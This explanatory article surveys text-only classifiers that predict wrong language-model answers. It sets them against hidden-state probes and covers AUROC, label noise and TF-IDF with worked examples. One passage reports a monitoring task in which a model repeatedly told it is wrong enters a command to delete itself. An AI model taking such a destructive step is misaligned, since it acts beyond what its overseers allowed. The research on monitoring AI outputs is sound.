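# Text-only baselines for detecting incorrect language model answers, and how they hold up over time

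## What a text-only baseline for wrong-answer detection is

A text-only baseline is a program that reads the text of an exchange with a language model, usually the question and the model's answer, and estimates how likely the answer is to be wrong. It has no answer key and no access to the model's internal computations. Researchers use it mainly as a comparison for monitors that do use those computations to detect errors. The comparison shows how much of a monitor's success could be achieved from the text alone.

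A text-only baseline for wrong-answer detection predicts whether a model's answer is correct using only the text of the prompt and response. If a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, for example, the baseline has to flag those 100 without seeing any marked answers, so that a person can check them or the system can hold them back. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) defines a version of this task in which the detector can also use the model's internals, but not a search engine or a second model.

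An answer is "wrong" here if it disagrees with a trusted reference. Other monitors detect flattery of the user or agents that fail at a task. Those are different prediction problems, and a good score on one is weak evidence that a method can detect wrong answers.

### What the different monitors read

Some monitors use only the visible text. The simplest measure surface features such as an answer's length or number of digits, or weight each word by how often it appears (a method called TF-IDF). Larger ones process the text with a small language model.

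Other monitors use output probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. A monitor can take the average or the lowest of these probabilities and treat a low value as a warning. But probability also depends on how long a sentence is and how common its words are. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, found that the model OPT-6.7B gave "The Earth is flat" a far higher probability than "The world is round and rotates". In a variant of this method, the monitor asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability the model gives to "True".

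A monitor can also ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, the best-known measure of this kind, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. This requires several extra runs per question, and a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will look reliable. Orgad and colleagues drew 30 answers per question and found enough of these repeated mistakes to treat them as a separate error type.

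Other monitors read a model's hidden states, the numbers (also called activations) that it computes between its input and its output. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, recorded the hidden states of the small model Qwen3-1.7B just before it wrote the first token of its answer. This gave 29 layers of 2,048 numbers each, or nearly 60,000 numbers per question. A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that turns such numbers into a prediction. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1.

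These families need different levels of access to the model. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) follows an earlier survey in calling methods black-box if they use only generated text, grey-box if they also use token probabilities, and white-box if they use hidden states. Someone who uses a model through a company's website usually has only black-box access.

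Text-only baselines and probes are both classifiers, programs that take a description of an item and return a score for some category, in this case "wrong". Researchers fit a classifier on a training set of answers whose correctness they know. They then measure it on a test set of different answers, because it could score well on the training set by memorising.

### How to score a monitor

Most of the studies in this field report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simpler meaning than the name suggests. Pick one wrong answer and one right answer at random: AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives the wrong one the higher score. Ties count as half, so

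AUROC = (pairs won + ½ × pairs tied) ÷ all pairs.

Suppose a monitor scores five answers, giving the three wrong ones 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and the two right ones 0.7 and 0.2. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one makes six pairs. The 0.9 is higher than both right answers' scores, while the 0.6 and the 0.3 are each higher than only the 0.2. The monitor therefore ranks the wrong answer higher in four of the six pairs, for an AUROC of 0.67. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The same calculation for the 1,000 questions uses 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs.

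Accuracy, the share of all answers that a monitor classifies correctly, is hard to interpret unless one knows what a constant guess would score. When errors are rare, a monitor can have high accuracy without finding any of them. A monitor that flags nothing is right about 900 of the 1,000 answers, which gives it 90% accuracy. The same problem arises when most answers are wrong. Qwen3-1.7B answered only 30% of Kazei's 784 questions correctly, so a classifier that always predicts "not correct" reaches 70% accuracy there.

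AUROC has a weakness of its own, which is that it describes a ranking, and a monitor in use has to decide where to raise the alarm. Once someone sets a threshold, other numbers matter. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are wrong. Suppose the monitor has a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, which sounds respectable:

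| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Right answers | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| All answers | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Of the 150 flagged answers only 60 are wrong, so precision is 40%. A person who checks the flags will find that most of them are false alarms. (Accuracy, incidentally, is 87%, worse than that of the monitor that flags nothing.)

These rates are not unusually poor. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a large language model with web search to label the names, dates and citations in other models' answers. When they planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, this pipeline caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered items. A monitor with those rates would catch about 81 of the 100 wrong answers in the opening case and raise about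 142 false alarms, for a precision of 36%. Obeso and colleagues also used the pipeline to produce the labels on which they trained and tested their probes, so the labels a detector learns from can themselves contain a fair number of mistakes.

Precision also depends on how often the model errs. If a better model got only 20 of the 1,000 questions wrong and the monitor kept the same true and false positive rates, it would raise 12 true alarms and 98 false ones. Precision would fall to 11%, though the AUROC could stay the same.

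### Why a probe needs a text comparison

A model computes its hidden states from text, so they probably reflect features such as the question's length, its topic, any year it mentions and the style of the answer. If one of these features is correlated with wrong answers, a probe can use it to predict error. An AUROC of 0.80 therefore shows only that something in the hidden states is correlated with error. If a classifier that counts words also reaches 0.80, the probe's score is little evidence about the model's internal knowledge.

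*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that read a model's hidden states over 48 tokens, before the model had stated an answer. On 73 held-out pairs, each made up of a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same question, the probe ranked the correct attempt higher 74% of the time. A TF-IDF classifier that read the text of the same 48 tokens did so 75% of the time, while token probabilities and features of the question reached only 52%. There are too few pairs for the one-point gap to be meaningful, but the probe shows no sign of an advantage over the text classifier.

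In an even more lopsided comparison, Li and colleagues asked models to supply the catalogue numbers of known software weaknesses and attack techniques, and counted an answer as wrong if it contained a number that does not exist. A probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.94, while a classifier that saw only the catalogue numbers in the answer reached 0.98. Some of the classifier's score may come from memorization, because the same invented number could appear in both the training and test data. Even so, readers could not have told from the probe's high score alone how easy the task was.

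Probes can also beat text-only baselines. Kazei compared probes with the strongest of four baselines that had no access to hidden states and were built from the words of the question, simple numeric features, and labels for subject and expected difficulty. In predicting correct answers, the probe on Qwen3-1.7B beat the best baseline by 3 percentage points of accuracy or less on Kazei's own questions. The probe on Llama 3.2 3B won by 21 to 25 points on two public trivia collections, roughly two to six times Qwen's margin on the same collections. Kazei counts a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats the baseline by more than noise. By that standard, the Llama result is substantial evidence, while the Qwen result on Kazei's own questions is almost none.

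Text-only baselines perform much better on some datasets than on others. In *HARISSA* (2026), a study of self-checks for models that run on local machines, a classifier that read only the question predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. On the medical questions of MedQA, its AUROC was 0.53, barely above chance. A probe that scores 0.74 would therefore only match the text-only baseline on BBH, but would beat it by 0.21 on MedQA.

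A probe that scores the same as a text-only baseline may still use information that isn't in the text. Two detectors can both score 0.80 and catch different errors, in which case combining them should work better than using either alone. But anyone arguing for the probe should have to show that it adds something, because it requires access to the model's internals and a text classifier doesn't.

### The early history of hidden-state error detection

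Early work made text comparisons urgent. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics, they filled sentence templates with values from a table and made false statements by using a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They recorded a model's hidden states as it read each statement, trained a small neural network on the states from five topics and tested it on the sixth. With the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

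Azaria and Mitchell included a text control. They trained the same kind of network on sentence representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model, and it reached only 54%. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written itself, the probe had an AUROC of 0.76 and the BERT version 0.60. These results are evidence for the probe, but the test was hard for a text classifier because it had to apply what it learned about cities and companies to animals. Azaria and Mitchell explained that they avoided training on the test topic because a classifier could then learn which types of sentence the model tends to get right, which they expected would raise accuracy considerably. A text-only baseline exploits similar patterns, and someone running a monitor in practice has no reason to exclude them.

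Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) closely reproduced the original numbers in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, but objected that many of the false statements were absurd ("The zebra uses flying for locomotion") and unlike anything a language model would write by mistake. When they built more realistic data from models' own answers to questions, they found that generalisation was still difficult.

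In 2024, Orgad and colleagues studied models' own answers, using four models and ten datasets. They found that the signal is strongest at the tokens that hold the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On the trivia collection TriviaQA, a probe at that position on Mistral-7B-Instruct reached an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.75 for the best method based on output probabilities. Their main comparison included no classifier trained on text, so it doesn't show how close to 0.85 one could have come using only the question and answer. Probes trained on one dataset also rarely beat output probabilities on another. Orgad and colleagues took this to mean that models encode truthfulness differently for different skills, but probes that had partly learned the quirks of each dataset's text would produce a similar pattern.

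Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with uncertainty measures and with the model's judgement of its own output. They also found that a probe trained on one model could detect fabricated details in text written by other models. The probe had no access to the computations that produced those mistakes, so the text itself must have contained enough information for another model to detect them. By 2026, *Masked by Consensus*, by Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, could cite several studies that traced much of the reported success of probes to patterns in the questions or found that outside models predict errors about as well.

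*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six benchmarks for detectors and found that four are flawed because they place the reference answer in the prompt. On one, HaluEval, a simple measure of word overlap between the false answer and the reference reached an AUROC of 0.98. That measure can't be used as a monitor because it needs the answer key, but its result shows that a high score on HaluEval proves little. On HaluBench, the overlap measure was at chance, while probes trained on labelled examples reached about 0.91. This doesn't show that a trained text classifier would also fail on HaluBench.

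Many of these comparisons draw their training and test answers from the same collection. Orgad and colleagues tested probes on datasets they had not trained them on, but they varied the task, not the date of the answers. A monitor in use has to judge answers written after it was built, to questions about newer events and perhaps from a newer model. A text-only baseline that works on last year's answers may do worse on this year's, and a probe could then look good only because the baseline is out of date.

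The other open question is which errors a text-only baseline can never detect. Given the same text, it returns the same score. Suppose a fault in a model's stored activations changes the year in an answer from 1969 to 1968 and leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. The sentence is as fluent and confident as before, so a classifier cannot detect the error unless it has learned the correct date. A probe might do better, provided that the fault detectably changes the hidden states it takes as input.

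## How a text-only classifier is built

To build a text-only baseline, a researcher starts from answers that a model has already given and chooses the input, the labels and the type of classifier. In one example from Kazei's question set, Qwen3-1.7B was asked who was the 27th US President, in office from 1909 to 1913. It answered Theodore Roosevelt, with an average token probability of about 95%, but the correct answer is William Howard Taft.

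### Choosing the input

A classifier that gets only the question can learn which topics the model is bad at, or that the model often fails on questions about recent years. It can't distinguish between two answers to the same question, so if the model answered Taft on one attempt and Roosevelt on the next, both would get the same score. Its advantage is that it can run before the model has written anything.

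A classifier that gets only the answer can use the answer's length, format, hedging and word choice. This works well when the answer would be wrong for any question. An invented catalogue number is always wrong, which helps explain why the number-only classifier of Li and colleagues scored so high. The method works less well for an answer like "Theodore Roosevelt", which is right for a question about the 26th US president but wrong for most other questions.

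To catch that mistake, a classifier needs the question, the answer, and a way to relate them. Many simple classifiers can't relate them because they add up a separate contribution from each word. For example, there are two correct and two incorrect ways to pair "26th" or "27th" with "Roosevelt" or "Taft". The two correct pairings together contain the same words as the two incorrect ones, so their combined scores are always equal. An additive classifier therefore can't score both incorrect pairings above both correct ones. It can only learn cruder patterns, such as that Roosevelt is a common wrong guess.

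Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a classifier can take this reasoning trace as input, up to a chosen token. The trace may contain an arithmetic slip or a reversed conclusion that the final answer doesn't show, but it is not a complete record of what the model computed. If the researcher cuts the trace after the model has stated its answer, the classifier is assessing an existing answer rather than predicting one.

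Even when a trace is cut early, its opening words could give a text classifier information about how soon an answer is coming, which can correlate with correctness. In the 48-token comparison from *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, the correct attempt stated its answer later than the incorrect one in 78% of the 237 pairs. The probe was right 76% of the time in those pairs, but only 52% of the time, which is about chance, in the other 52. It may therefore have mostly detected how soon an answer was coming.

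The amount of text matters too, because a baseline that gets too little of the visible text makes a probe look better than it is. In a multiple-choice test on cybersecurity, Li and colleagues first gave their baseline only the text of the option the model had chosen, then the model's full response. The baseline also used token probabilities, so it wasn't text-only, but only the text changed between the two runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, which tended to explain its choices, the baseline's AUROC rose from 0.747 to 0.770. For Qwen2.5-7B, which usually returned just a letter, it hardly changed. With the fuller text, the AUROC gain from adding Llama's hidden states shrank from 0.060 to 0.038.

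### Deciding which answers are wrong

The simplest way to label answers is exact match, in which a program extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference. This suits multiple-choice and numerical questions. To make the answer easier to extract, *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models as judges, includes an instruction to write the chosen letter five times in a row. It also uses GPT-4o-mini to check whether the response is correct, given the question and the reference answer.

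Researchers can label computer code as correct or incorrect by running unit tests, which check the program's output on inputs for which the right output is known. The labels can be wrong if the tests cover too few cases to catch faulty programs, or if they are so specific that they reject programs that work.

Free text is harder to label. One common approach measures how many words an answer shares with the reference and counts the answer as right if the overlap passes a threshold. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". One of the answer's six words matches, so precision is 1/6, and the answer contains the whole reference, so recall is 1. F1, the usual way of combining the two, is 2 × (1/6 × 1) ÷ (1/6 + 1) ≈ 0.29. Several studies set the threshold at 0.5, which would label this correct sentence as wrong, even though the single word "Paris"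 would score 1.

This kind of mistake can make a useless detector look good. If long answers are labelled as incorrect, a detector that only measures length will match the labels. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) showed that this happens in practice in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, which compared seven ways of labelling answers across four models and four question collections. Length alone was competitive with established detection methods under most of the word-overlap labels, but it came last when another language model judged the answers. On 450 answers that people also rated, the judge models agreed with the human raters better than the overlap measures did.

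Label errors that have nothing to do with the detector are less harmful, but they still lower its score. Let *a* be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and *b* the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. The formula that Santilli and colleagues derive for this case simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 100 of which are wrong, a labelling method that is 95% accurate on both right and wrong answers would correctly label 95 wrong answers as wrong, but would also label 45 right ones as wrong. So *b* is 95/140, or 0.68, and *a* is 855/860, or 0.99. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would then appear to have 0.70. The same formula applies to every detector, so with enough data their order stays the same. But errors related to length or style can change the order, and a classifier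 trained on labels with such errors will also learn to reproduce them.

Judge models are now a common alternative to word overlap for grading answers. Kazei had Qwen3-1.7B grade its own answers against the references as correct, wrong or a refusal, and a much larger model with web search grade them again. The two graders agreed on 682 of 784 answers, or 87%. Given how often each grader used each label, they would have agreed on 40.9% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is (0.870 − 0.409) ÷ (1 − 0.409) = 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In the most common type of disagreement, with 45 cases, Qwen accepted an answer that the larger model rejected.

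Disagreements on this scale can matter a lot when the comparison is close. The probe's accuracy at predicting correct answers was 6.0 percentage points higher than a TF-IDF classifier's under Qwen's labels, and 9.8 points higher under the stricter labels. Changing the grader moved the result by almost 4 points, which is more than the probe's 2.4-point lead over the strongest baseline under the original labels.

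Reference answers can also be wrong. An early version of Kazei's question set gave 2.197 microseconds as the half-life of the muon, a subatomic particle. That is the muon's mean lifetime, and its half-life is about 1.52 microseconds. A validation check caught the mistake, but until then any grader who followed the reference would have marked the right answer wrong.

Whoever builds the classifier also has to decide how to handle refusals. Qwen3-1.7B declined to answer 147 of the 784 questions, nearly always with an opening such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". If refusals count as incorrect answers, a classifier that gets the answer text can score well by recognising these openings, without detecting any false claims. Kazei's own baselines used only the question, so they couldn't rely on these openings. For a monitor meant to catch false claims, it makes more sense to remove refusals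 or report them separately.

### Length, counted features and bags of words

The weakest text classifier uses only the length of the answer. It is still worth running because *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports consistent length patterns in hallucinated answers across the tasks of the HaluEval benchmark. If length alone scores nearly as well as a probe, the probe adds little predictive value beyond length.

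Kazei's classifier uses a few more features of the question: the number of characters and words, whether it contains a year and which one, the numbers of capitalised words, digits and commas, and whether it ends with a question mark. A classifier with so few inputs can't memorise much, and a person can check what each input contributes.

A bag of words replaces this hand-picked list with a count for every word in a vocabulary. It is called a bag because it discards word order, so "Taft succeeded Roosevelt" and "Roosevelt succeeded Taft" have identical counts. Adding two-word sequences as features recovers some of the order, since only the first sentence contains "succeeded Roosevelt". Raw counts are still largest for words such as "the" and "was", which appear almost everywhere and seldom distinguish one answer from another.

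### TF-IDF with logistic regression

TF-IDF corrects for this by giving more weight to words that occur in few texts. The inverse document frequency, or idf, of a word is

idf = ln((1 + N) ÷ (1 + df)) + 1,

where N is the number of training texts, df is the number of them that contain the word, and ln is the natural logarithm. This is the default in scikit-learn, the Python library that Kazei used. With N = 1,000, a word found in 9 texts has an idf of ln(1001/10) + 1 = 5.61. A word found in 499 texts has an idf of ln(1001/500) + 1 = 1.69.

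The classifier multiplies the idf by the term frequency, tf, which is the number of times the word occurs in the text. Many versions dampen tf, because a word that occurs ten times is rarely ten times as informative. The sublinear version replaces tf with 1 + ln(tf), so one occurrence counts as 1, two as 1.69 and ten as 3.30. The program then usually divides all the values for a text by the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives every text a vector of length 1, so long answers don't get larger values just because they are long.

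Logistic regression turns these values into a probability. It multiplies each value x by a learned weight w and adds a constant c:

z = c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong. A word raises p if its weight is positive and lowers p if its weight is negative. A word's high idf doesn't determine the sign of its weight, because the weights are learned from the labelled examples.

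To find the weights, the fitting program minimises

½ × (sum of all squared weights) + C × (sum of the losses).

If p is the predicted probability that an answer is wrong, the loss is −ln(p) for a wrong answer and −ln(1 − p) for a right one, so the loss is large when the classifier is confident and mistaken. The objective's first term is the L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. A vocabulary of words and word pairs can easily be larger than the number of training answers, and without the penalty the classifier could memorise the training labels. A smaller C makes the penalty relatively stronger. Idf gives rare words larger feature values, so a rare word can influence the score with a smaller weight and therefore a smaller penalty.

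Suppose a model answers an art question with "It was probably Turner, probably in 1840". To keep the arithmetic short, let the classifier's vocabulary contain only "probably", which occurs in 9 of the 1,000 training texts, and "was", which occurs in 499. The fitted weights are 2.0 for "probably" and −0.5 for "was", and the constant is −2.2.

| | "probably" | "was" |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences in the answer | 2 | 1 |
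| 1 + ln(tf) | 1.69 | 1.00 |
| idf | 5.61 | 1.69 |
| Product | 9.49 | 1.69 |
| After division by 9.64 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| Weight | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Contribution to z | 1.97 | −0.09 |

Adding these gives z = −2.2 + 1.97 − 0.09 = −0.32, so p = 0.42. Without the two hedges, the answer would be "It was Turner, in 1840". The vector would contain only "was", with a value of 1, and z would be −2.7, so p would be 0.06. The classifier has learned that hedged answers are more often wrong. It has no information about Turner or 1840, so it would give the same score if the model had named another painter whose name was also missing from the vocabulary.

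Kazei specifies a baseline of this kind in enough detail for others to rebuild it. It uses one- and two-word features from the question, drops any feature that occurs in only one training text (min_df = 2) or in more than 95% of them (max_df = 0.95), and applies the sublinear term frequency. The classifier is a logistic regression with C = 1.0. Kazei divided the questions into five parts, fitted the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The probe went through the same rotation. These are the resulting accuracies at predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly:

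| | All 784 questions | 153 obscure questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the more common label | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| TF-IDF | 76.7% | 75.2% |
| Counted features | 77.3% | 83.0% |
| Counted features and subject | 77.9% | 81.1% |
| Counted features, subject and expected difficulty | 80.0% | 81.1% |
| Hidden-state probe, best layer | 82.4% | 80.5% |

A classifier using a handful of counts did slightly better than TF-IDF on the full set and much better on the obscure questions, where it also beat the probe. The obscure set is small, and the count-based classifier led TF-IDF there by only about 12 questions. Still, the result is a good reason to run several text classifiers and compare the probe with the best of them, since more elaborate classifiers don't always do better. The baseline with expected difficulty isn't strictly text-only, because the difficulty label came from the design of the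 question set and not from the question's wording.

Li and colleagues use a larger feature set, which combines one- and two-word features with sequences of three to five characters and allows up to 50,000 features of each type. Character sequences can match parts of words that never appear whole in the training data, which helps with misspellings, names and catalogue numbers. Li and colleagues also tune the strength of the L2 penalty, using only the training part of each split. The vocabulary and idf values are also fitted to data, so they too must come from the training data alone. When the test answers come from a later period, the training data must predate that period.

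### Sentence embeddings and predictions made in advance

TF-IDF treats "physician" and "doctor" as unrelated. An embedding model, by contrast, converts texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If the researcher leaves the embedding model unchanged (frozen) and fits only a small classifier on its output, the method needs little more labelled data than TF-IDF does. Azaria and Mitchell used this type of classifier as their BERT control.

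Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, compared embeddings with word sequences as inputs to "assessors", classifiers that predict from the question alone whether a language model will answer correctly. Because an assessor doesn't need the model's answer, it can be used to avoid running the model on questions the model is likely to fail, and persuasive wrong answers can't mislead it. The researchers turned each question into numbers in four ways: with word sequences, with two older methods that build on embeddings of single words or parts of words, and with a recent embedding model from OpenAI. They combined each of these with three classifiers, two versions of logistic regression and one method based on decision trees, and fitted all twelve combinations for each of 41 language models. The training questions came from MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult exam questions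 in many subjects.

Most of the 492 assessors did little better than chance on new questions from the same collection, and some did worse. Only a few came close to an AUROC of 0.7. None of the four ways of representing the question was consistently best, so the modern embeddings had no clear advantage over word sequences. Compared with these assessors, the question-only classifier in *HARISSA* was ordinary on medical questions and unusually good on BBH.

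To test the assessors' practical usefulness, Pacchiardi and colleagues considered a system that refuses every question for which the predicted chance of success is too low. They measured the share of questions it could accept while keeping the error rate among them below a set limit. With a limit of 20%, the best combinations of model and assessor could accept a good share of the questions. The share fell drastically at 10%, and for limits stricter than 5% it was close to zero for every assessor. The results were even worse when the assessors, still trained on MMLU-Pro, had to predict success on BBH.

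These results are weak, but an assessor uses only the question, so they don't show that a text-only baseline with access to the model's answer would also fail. They do show that question difficulty, at least as these methods measure it, explains only a small part of which exam questions a model gets wrong.

### Fine-tuned encoders and language models

A stronger option is to train the text model itself. An encoder such as DeBERTa is a moderately sized language model that processes a whole text at once and produces a representation of it, but doesn't generate text. To fine-tune one, the researcher adds a small classifier on top and trains the whole network on labelled answers. A fine-tuned encoder can use word order and negation, and can relate words in the answer to words in the question. The limit on additive classifiers therefore doesn't apply to it, and with enough examples it could learn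 that Roosevelt goes with "26th" and Taft with "27th". However, it needs more labelled data than logistic regression, and a large network can memorise a small training set.

The text classifiers of Kazei and of Li and colleagues were all logistic regressions on words, characters or simple features. If a probe beats one of them, the hidden states contain something that a linear classifier couldn't get from the text, though a fine-tuned encoder might have.

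Researchers can also fine-tune a language model that generates text. Generalized Correctness Models, which a later section covers, are language models that learn from records of past answers to predict whether a new answer is correct. But more capacity doesn't guarantee a better result. Pacchiardi and colleagues fine-tuned small language models as assessors and left them out of the main comparison because they performed worse than the simpler methods.

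Finally, a researcher can skip training and prompt a large language model to estimate whether the answer is wrong. This is similar to using a judge model for labelling, except that the monitor's prompt doesn't include the reference answer. A large model may well have learned that Taft was the 27th president, and can then catch the error by answering the question itself. That makes it a useful monitor but a different kind of baseline. If it beats a probe, it may do so because it has learned more facts than the monitored model, and not because the text contained clues to the error. A comparison is easier to interpret if it includes both a simple text classifier and a strong prompted model.

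Prompted models don't always outperform trained classifiers. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared the two on tasks about chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. In one of their seven main tasks, the prompted model or classifier gets part of a chain of thought and predicts whether the model that is writing it will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Another is to predict whether a model that has repeatedly been told it is wrong will enter a command to delete itself. Others concern whether a model deferred to a hint or gave an answer that it rarely gives. None of the seven is detecting wrong answers.

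The prompted monitors all used GPT-5.2, with either a task description alone or a description and a few labelled examples. Ivanova and colleagues scored each method by multiplying the share of positive cases it identified by the share of negative cases it identified. On this measure, a coin flip scores 0.25 and a monitor that always outputs the same label scores 0. They also tested every method outside its training distribution, for example by fitting it on moral dilemmas and testing it on questions about everyday physics. In these tests, TF-IDF with logistic regression and all three types of hidden-state probe beat the prompted monitors on average over the seven tasks.

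Results varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. GPT-5.2 did especially badly at predicting when the reasoning would stop, because outside the training distribution it predicted an imminent stop in at least 93% of cases, when the true share was half. On the task about hints from a "Stanford professor", TF-IDF fell from 0.65 on familiar data to 0.40 on the physics questions, below the 0.46 of GPT-5.2 without examples. On rare answers, TF-IDF stayed at 0.24, which is chance. Ivanova and colleagues warn against reading too much into an average of seven tasks. They also point out that the trained methods had the advantage of more examples: 46,160 for the stopping task, while the prompted monitors had a handful or none.

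Ivanova and colleagues discarded a version of the hint task that is more relevant to wrong answers. In that version the professor's hint could be incorrect, and the prompted monitors reached an AUROC above 0.96. The researchers explain that a monitor could often succeed just by checking whether the model had answered the question correctly, which they call an easy task for a skilled monitor. They then made the hint always correct so that this check no longer helped. In both versions the monitors had to detect deference to the hint, so the 0.96 isn't a measurement of error detection. But it suggests that TF-IDF's advantage over prompted models in this suite would not carry over to wrong answers, at least on questions that the monitor can answer itself.

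## Why surface text can predict wrong answers

A classifier without knowledge of the relevant facts can still detect wrong answers better than chance, for three reasons. The question may be a type that the language model often gets wrong. The model may word its wrong answers differently from its correct ones, with more hedging, greater length or fewer specifics. Or the people who built the dataset may have given right and wrong answers different styles.

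Question difficulty and answer wording can also help a monitor in use, because they come from the model and from what people ask it. Style differences introduced when the dataset was built disappear once the classifier runs on a model's answers to real questions. A benchmark score doesn't show which of these cues a classifier uses, and a hidden-state probe can use all of them too.

### Questions that the model often fails

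*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) tries to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the question alone. The probe used the hidden state of Llama 3 8B just before the model answered to predict whether the answer would be right. For comparison, a second classifier made the same prediction from the output of sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, on the same questions. sBERT has no access to Llama and is too small to store many facts, so this classifier has to rely on simple properties of the question. The second classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six question collections.

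Seo and colleagues describe three shortcuts that could explain these scores. The first is the question's subject. In ParaRel, a collection of short factual questions, Llama got nearly everything right in some subjects and nearly everything wrong in others, so a classifier can predict well by recognising the subject. The second is the question's format, because a model that guesses between two options is right half the time, while a guess at an open question is almost always wrong. The third is incomplete reference answers. If the reference for Daniel Bernoulli's field lists only physics, a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a classifier can learn that questions of this kind tend to be marked wrong. This shortcut reflects a fault in the labels rather than a weakness of the model, so it would not help a monitor in use.

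To remove the subject shortcut, the researchers regrouped the data so that no subject appeared in both the training and test questions. The table gives the AUROCs for ParaRel and Explain, a set of questions that need long answers.

| | sBERT, question only | Hidden-state probe | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same subjects | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
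| Explain, same subjects | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

Both classifiers got much worse when they could no longer use the subject. The probe's lead roughly doubled on ParaRel but fell by more than half on Explain, so a high score on familiar subjects is little help in predicting how much the probe will add on new ones.

Seo and colleagues interpret the probe's lead as a measure of the model's self-awareness, but some of the lead could come from the 8-billion-parameter model representing the question in more detail than sBERT does. The sBERT classifier is also not wholly independent of Llama. It learned which subjects are hard from Llama's right and wrong answers, and it would have learned a different list from another model's answers.

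An even simpler classifier can match a sophisticated detector if the dataset mixes easy and hard tasks. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined ReDeEP, then the leading detector for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question. An answer counts as hallucinated if the documents don't support it. ReDeEP uses the model's internals to estimate how much an answer draws on the documents and how much on the model's stored knowledge.

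The standard test for such detectors, RAGTruth, combines question answering, summarisation and "data-to-text", in which the model turns structured data into prose. Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else. On answers by Llama 2 7B, this rule had an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.733 and 0.746 for the two versions of ReDeEP and 0.704 for Azaria and Mitchell's probe design.

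The rule does so well because the model fails far more often at data-to-text. The published results imply that about 82% of the data-to-text answers in the test set were hallucinated, against 35% for question answering and 34% for summaries. If the three tasks are equally common, the rule catches 54% of all hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 12% of the others. For any yes-or-no rule, counting ties as half gives

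AUROC = ½ × (1 + recall − false-alarm rate) = ½ × (1 + 0.54 − 0.12) = 0.71.

Within any one task, the rule gives every answer the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. ReDeEP also did much worse within tasks, with AUROCs of 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text, which is worse than chance. Its overall score of 0.73 therefore came mostly from telling the tasks apart. This is easy to do from a model's internals, since the data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a distinctive data format, and a linear probe on the last layer identified those prompts perfectly.

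Simple linear probes that Dubanowska and colleagues trained themselves did find some signal. They scored 0.69 on question answering, 0.66 on data-to-text and 0.64 on summaries, though these results are from the best layers. When probes trained on RAGTruth were tested on SQuAD, another question-answering collection, the scores fell to about 0.51, so what they had learned within each task didn't transfer.

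### Differences in the model's own wording

Isolating the effect of wording requires comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. The 48-token comparison in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* did this, so question difficulty can't explain TF-IDF's 75% score. The timing of the answer may explain part of that score, but timing is also a property of the model's own text.

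The invented catalogue numbers in the study by Li and colleagues are another natural difference, since the models really did produce them.

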